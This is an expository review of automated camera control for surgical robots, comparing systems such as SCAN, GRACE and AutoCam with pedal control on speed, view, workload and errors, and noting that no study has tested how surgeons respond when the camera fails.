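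Recording the cause of every error helps a designer decide what to change. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* reports a trial of remote robot control in which ordinary manual control produced no failures in 80 attempts, while two arrangements that automated part of the work had failure rates of 15 and 18.75 per cent. The automated parts caused these failures, often because small errors in the robot's map accumulated until the robot got lost. A designer who knows this can see the need to improve the navigation or return it to the operator, which the total error rate alone would not show.

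The share of failures missed is harder to measure, because a good system may not fail during a trial. Researchers can stage failures, but people who see many of them learn to expect them. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that repeating a few types of failure can give drivers practice in responding to those types. Testing many participants with one surprise failure each gives a more realistic result than testing a few with twenty each.

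A short trial also can't show that serious failures are rare enough. If the automation runs for 300 hours without one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one per 100 hours. To detect loss of skill, the designer has to test people without the automation before they start using it and again months later. And no trial can determine how many slips are as bad as one missed failure. The people responsible for the system have to decide that, preferably before they see the results.

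## Evidence from camera control in robotic surgery

Several research groups have built automatic cameras for surgical robots and compared them with manual control, so we can check which parts of the balance they have measured.

### What the pedal does

On the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot, the camera moves with both of the surgeon's hands while the pedal is down. Pasini, Mariani and colleagues, in *A virtual suturing task*, give the rule that links the camera to the hands:

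camera movement = −s × (left-hand movement + right-hand movement) / 2

Here s is a scale factor. If s is 0.5, moving both hands 4 centimetres to the right moves the camera 2 centimetres to the left, so the picture seems to follow the hands. Moving only one hand moves the camera half as far.

This may leave the surgeon's hands in an awkward position. A second pedal, the clutch, disconnects the hand controls entirely so that the surgeon can move them back to a comfortable position. One change of view can therefore interrupt the operation twice. In a later experiment on stitching, Pasini, Mariani and colleagues (*GRACE*, 2023) found that people pressed both pedals more often with a manual camera than with an automatic one.

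People avoid some of these interruptions by working with a bad view or letting an instrument drift out of sight. Participants in the GRACE experiment rated their view under pedal control at 3.5 on a scale from 0 (best) to 5 (worst). Counting pedal presses therefore underestimates the problem, because it misses the view changes that surgeons needed but didn't make.

### How an automatic camera chooses a view

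Da Col, Mariani and colleagues, in *SCAN*, describe an automatic camera for a research version of the da Vinci robot. The version that Da Col and colleagues later tested on animal tissue repeats four steps continuously:

1. It calculates where the tip of each instrument is from the positions of the robot's joints. It doesn't analyse the picture, so smoke and blood can't hide the instruments from it.
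2. It chooses the point to put in the centre of the picture. The surgeon decides whether this is the tip of one instrument or the midpoint between the two.
3. It aims the camera. Since the camera enters the body through a small incision and has to pivot there, the software draws a line from the incision to the chosen point and places the camera on it.
4. It sets the distance, which is how it zooms. When following one instrument, it keeps a fixed distance. When following the midpoint, it backs away as the instruments separate:

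distance = 10 cm + 10 cm × (gap between instruments / 20 cm)

With the instruments 4 centimetres apart, the camera stays 12 centimetres from the midpoint. If they move 16 centimetres apart, it retreats to 18.

A camera also has to stay clear of tissue and within the reach of its robot arm. *AutoCam* (Banks, Moore and colleagues, 2025) handles this for a second camera, which another arm holds inside the body. The surgeon marks out a box that the camera may not enter. If the ideal position lies inside the box, the software moves that position to the nearest face of the box and turns the camera back towards its target.

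In a test of the whole system, limits of this kind applied 40 per cent of the time. The camera's angle differed from the ideal by an average of 67 degrees when they applied and 7 degrees when they did not. Yet in a separate test, at least one of the camera's two lenses could see the target 99.84 per cent of the time. Keeping the instruments in view is therefore only a minimum standard, because a visible target can still be hard to work on.

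All of these cameras follow the instruments or an object the surgeon is holding. If a vessel starts to bleed somewhere else, the bleeding does not cause the camera to move there.

### Cameras that recognise what the surgeon is doing

A camera that always follows the instruments moves the picture even when the surgeon needs it to stay still, such as when pushing a needle through tissue. GRACE tries to avoid this by recognising four gestures in stitching:

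| Gesture | What the camera does |
|---|---|
| Reaching for the needle | Stays still |
| Positioning the needle | Follows the instruments, but stays near the line of stitches |
| Pushing the needle through | Moves in close and stays still |
| Pulling the thread through | Follows the instruments again, giving more weight to the other hand |

Two neural networks, one for each arm, recognise gestures from the position, speed, orientation and jaw opening of the instruments. The software acts on the prediction with the higher confidence. Pasini and colleagues trained the networks on recordings of people stitching with a manually controlled camera, and tested them on people whose recordings they had left out of the training.

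The networks identified the gesture correctly about 84 per cent of the time. Most mistakes came when one gesture changed to the next, particularly between positioning the needle and pushing it in, because the instruments barely move at that point. Recognition also slowed the system from 30 updates a second to 7. It steadies the picture but introduces a new kind of failure, because an error can move the camera during a stitch or give a poor view.

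This problem hardly arose in the earlier virtual version. Its software had the exact intended position of every stitch, and changed the camera's behaviour when an instrument crossed an invisible boundary around one of those positions. A surgeon working on a real patient can't supply those positions in advance.

### Speed and a better view

In the first SCAN experiment, 12 people without medical training picked up eight rings one at a time and placed each on a particular peg. They worked faster with the automatic camera than with the pedal, and their instruments spent less time out of view.

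The task suited the automatic camera, though. The researchers counted a placement only if the camera was within 10 centimetres of the peg, a rule they added to force people to move the camera. In some modes the automatic camera already stayed 10 centimetres from the point it was following. Automating the camera would help less in an operation that needs few changes of view.

The same people also tried a semi-automatic camera. They could move it by hand, and it moved by itself only when they pressed a pedal. It kept the instruments in view better than the manual camera, but people worked no faster with it. This suggests that the automatic camera saved time by sparing people the pedals, not just by showing them more. But the semi-automatic mode had more pedals to learn, and people got better at it between their first and second attempts, so more practice might have changed the result.

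*Development and evaluation of an autonomous camera control algorithm* (Eslamian, Pandya and Reisner, 2020) tested 20 people, four of them surgeons. It compared an automatic camera with the pedal and with an experienced operator who moved the camera with a joystick. The automatic camera did better than the pedal on efficiency and progress through the task. It also kept the picture better centred and zoomed than either alternative, with both instruments in view. The advantage over the human operator is impressive, but it concerns the picture, not how well people did the task.

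The bladder study was closer to real surgery. Ten urologists finished it, each working once with the pedal and once with the automatic camera, in random order. They spread out and measured a piece of pig bowel, marked where to cut it, and sewed it into a pouch. The average time was 34 minutes with the pedal and 33 with the automatic camera, but the results differed with experience among residents (doctors still in training), fellows (specialists early in their careers), and attendings (senior surgeons).

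| | Residents | Fellows | Attendings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total time | 1 min 49 s faster | 1 min 41 s faster | 2 min 44 s slower |
| Reduction in time with an instrument out of view | 9 min 16 s | 3 min 37 s | 5 min 10 s |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 91 | 73 | 57 |

The attendings had their instruments in view for five minutes longer and still took more time. Da Col and colleagues attribute this to habit, which is plausible because the attendings had used the pedal for years and, like everyone else, had five minutes to get used to the automatic camera. Experts may also lose little by moving the camera themselves and so have little to gain from automating it. The differences may be due to chance, since there were only ten surgeons split into three groups. The researchers also used a statistical test that treats a surgeon's two runs as coming from different people, which makes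 small changes harder to detect.

GRACE saved more time. Ten people without medical training made 11 stitches in a practice pad inside a mannequin, twice with each of three cameras. GRACE saved a median of 65 seconds (21 per cent) compared with the pedal, and 19 seconds (8 per cent) compared with SCAN.

The comparison with SCAN is fairer than the one with the pedal, because each person used those two cameras on the same day, in random order. Everyone had used the pedal two weeks earlier, so that the researchers could train the networks on the recordings. Pasini and colleagues hoped the gap would limit the effect of practice, but people still remember some of what they learned after two weeks, so some of the 21 per cent probably comes from practice.

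The virtual experiment is more convincing on this point, because its ten participants alternated between the pedal and the automatic camera. With the automatic camera, they were faster and moved the instruments shorter distances. On the real robot, GRACE saved time but didn't shorten the distances.

Automatic cameras may also help people learn. In *An Experimental Comparison towards Autonomous Camera Navigation to Optimize Training*, Mariani, Vendrame and Menciassi (2020) randomly assigned 26 novices to practise in virtual reality with either a manual or an automatic camera. After training, the automatic group scored higher on measures that combine time and accuracy. The researchers suggest that these trainees may also have picked up good camera habits by watching the automatic camera. This is encouraging for beginners, but it doesn't show whether experts would still control the camera well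 after a year without doing so.

### Workload, comfort and preference

Working faster doesn't always feel easier. The table shows how the automatic camera compared with the pedal in each experiment on operating.

| | Speed | Instruments in view | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eslamian and colleagues | More efficient | Better view | Lower |
| Da Col and colleagues, rings | Faster | More of the time | Task felt easier |
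| Da Col and colleagues, bladder | No detectable difference | More of the time | Not measured |
| Pasini and colleagues, virtual stitching | Faster | Not measured | Lower |
| Pasini and colleagues, GRACE | Faster | Not measured | No detectable difference |

GRACE lowered workload compared with SCAN but not compared with the pedal. Pasini and colleagues suggest this may be because people using the pedal saved effort by working with a poor view. If so, the automatic camera gave them a better view for about the same effort.

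A moving camera view can also make people feel sick. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants rated their motion sickness at 3 with SCAN and 0.8 with GRACE, which moved the camera much less. This matters because a surgeon may have to look into the console for hours, while the participants stitched for only a few minutes at a time.

Opinions of the automatic camera differed between groups of users. In the ring experiment, 11 of the 12 participants preferred it, and most of them already knew how to use the manual one. The residents in the bladder study liked it too, but the attendings gave it an average usability score of 57, well below 68, the usual threshold for good usability.

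### Telling the camera what to do

A surgeon can give the camera orders instead of letting it follow the instruments. In ordinary keyhole surgery, where the surgeon holds the instruments directly, these orders usually go to an assistant who holds the camera. A robot called AESOP later held the camera instead, controlled at first by foot and then by voice. The SCAN paper cites research in which foot control of AESOP was more accurate than a human assistant, and voice control was even more accurate, though it took longer to learn and was less intuitive.

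Paul, Jawad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Voice-Enabled Autonomous Camera Control System*, combined the two approaches. Their camera followed the instruments by itself but also responded to commands such as "track left" and "find my tools". Another command made it keep the current position of an instrument tip in view from then on. A surgeon could use this to keep a vessel in view by pointing at it, which partly solves the problem of a camera that follows only the instruments.

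Twenty people did tasks that required them to direct the camera to particular places, using either this system or a human operator who took spoken instructions. Seven of the 11 complaints about camera control with the automatic system concerned the zoom, mostly that it was slow. One person disliked that it zoomed in whenever they held the instruments still. The human operator zoomed faster but sometimes moved the camera somewhere the person didn't want, and several people said that giving directions distracted them from the task.

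Waiting for a slow zoom takes up time in the middle of a step, just as pressing the pedal does, even though the surgeon's hands stay connected to the instruments during the wait.

Speech recognition adds its own delay. Elazzazi (2022), in *A Natural Language Interface To The Da Vinci Surgical Robot*, tested two recognition systems on a set of practised phrases. The online system recognised more than 94 per cent of them but took over 1.5 seconds to respond, while the local system took 0.6 seconds but recognised only 86 per cent. At these rates, if a surgeon gave 50 commands during an operation, the online system would make up to three errors and add at least 75 seconds of waiting, and the local system would make seven errors and add 30 seconds. Both may make more errors in an operating theatre, which is noisier than the test setting.

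### Errors

None of the table's comparisons with the pedal has a count of surgical mistakes among its main results. In the bladder study, no expert examined the finished pouches, so nobody knows whether the stitches were better or worse. Mariani's scores combine accuracy with speed, so a trainee could have scored higher by being faster. In the one mishap reported from the virtual stitching experiment, a participant using the pedal lost track of the needle after four of the seven stitches and couldn't finish.

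Banks and colleagues did count errors, in a pilot study with six novices. Each novice used a robot arm to move a ring along a wire and back while trying not to let the ring touch the wire. They did this with the normal camera held still, with a second camera held still, and with the second camera moving automatically. In both second-camera conditions, they could also see the normal camera's picture.

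| | Normal camera only | Fixed second camera | Automatic second camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 79.8 s | 70.6 s | 74.3 s |
| Collisions | 19.3 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Total time in contact with the wire | 22.1 s | 20.3 s | 34.9 s |

Neither these differences nor those in workload were statistically significant. Average frustration was highest with the automatic camera. Six people are far too few to establish Banks and colleagues' conclusion that people may be able to work just as effectively from the automatic camera's viewpoint. The ring touched the wire for 58 per cent longer with the automatic camera than with the normal one, and a real difference of that size would matter a great deal in surgery if an instrument were touching an artery.

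The automatic camera might cause errors here because the directions of the hand controls changed to match the view as the camera moved around the wire. The same hand movement could therefore send the ring a different way from one moment to the next. A larger experiment could test this by comparing errors made while the camera was turning with those made while it was still.

The pilot can't show whether an automatic camera prevents errors by removing the need to switch to camera control, because nobody had to press a pedal to move the camera in any of the three conditions. It tests only the drawback of working from a moving view, without the benefit that is supposed to offset it.

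### What surgeons use and what researchers have tested

Robotic camera holders have been available for ordinary keyhole surgery for years, and AESOP was the first to gain approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. AutoLap, a later device, can follow an instrument that the surgeon selects. In these studies, the standard method of camera control on surgical consoles still uses a pedal. In 2021, Da Col and colleagues considered SCAN far from ready for the operating theatre.

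*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025), the most recent survey, reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist surgeons autonomously, about 70 per cent of which concerned cameras. It concludes that most of this technology is still in pre-clinical development. That is probably right, but the review can't establish what hospitals are using in 2026, because it selected studies that used physical models (62 per cent), simulations (19 per cent) or animal tissue (19 per cent).

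Newer camera systems adapt more to the operation. A 2024 system by Chen and colleagues changes how it follows the instruments in different phases of a task. According to Colan and colleagues, it cut completion time by about 25 per cent in a test where ten participants moved objects around on a model. Other systems have followed instruments while surgeons cut pieces of animal tissue, or have learned a surgeon's preferences from experience. None of these systems was tested during a full operation on a patient.

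The review's table lists a lower workload for GRACE than for standard control, but the original study found a lower workload only in comparison with SCAN.

### The camera never failed on purpose

The case for removing switches is fairly good. People using GRACE didn't have to press the camera pedal, and they used the clutch less. A surgeon may still have to interrupt the work to choose a mode with another pedal, correct the view or give a spoken command. But an automatic camera ought to prevent some errors in an operation that needs frequent changes of view.

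There is almost no evidence about the harm an automated camera could do when it fails. The studies of SCAN, GRACE and AutoCam did not deliberately make the camera fail to see how people would respond, and the other experiments report no such test among their main results. Colan and colleagues sort the field's remaining problems into four groups, which are matching surgeons' preferences, understanding the procedure, learning to work together, and communication, and they do not include surgeons' responses to a failing camera.

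Failures presumably did happen, since GRACE misread about one gesture sample in six. Pasini and colleagues reported how often the networks were wrong but not how people reacted, so we can't tell whether people made worse stitches when the camera control failed.

The bladder study came closest to measuring handovers. Surgeons could stop the automatic camera with a pedal and move it themselves, and the researchers asked them to do this only if the view was poor. Each press would have marked a moment when a surgeon judged that the camera had failed, but the study doesn't report how often this happened, how long it took, or what the instruments were doing at the time. In the ring experiment's semi-automatic mode, people did move between automatic and manual control, but they were under no pressure to take over quickly.

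Taking the camera back might also be hard. With the pedal, the robot lines up the hand controls to point the same way as the instruments before it reconnects them. An automatic camera leaves no pause for this, so a mismatch can build up as the view turns. The participants moving rings didn't find the mismatch a serious nuisance, but it might be one for a surgeon who suddenly has to take over with a curved needle halfway through tissue.

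Researchers could test this without a patient by having experienced surgeons stitch animal tissue and, at one unannounced moment, making the camera freeze or follow the wrong instrument. They could measure how long the surgeon takes to notice, how far the instruments move out of sight, and whether the next stitch goes wrong. Testing 20 surgeons with one surprise failure each would give only a rough answer. Even if all of them noticed the failure in time, the true share of surgeons who would miss it could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.
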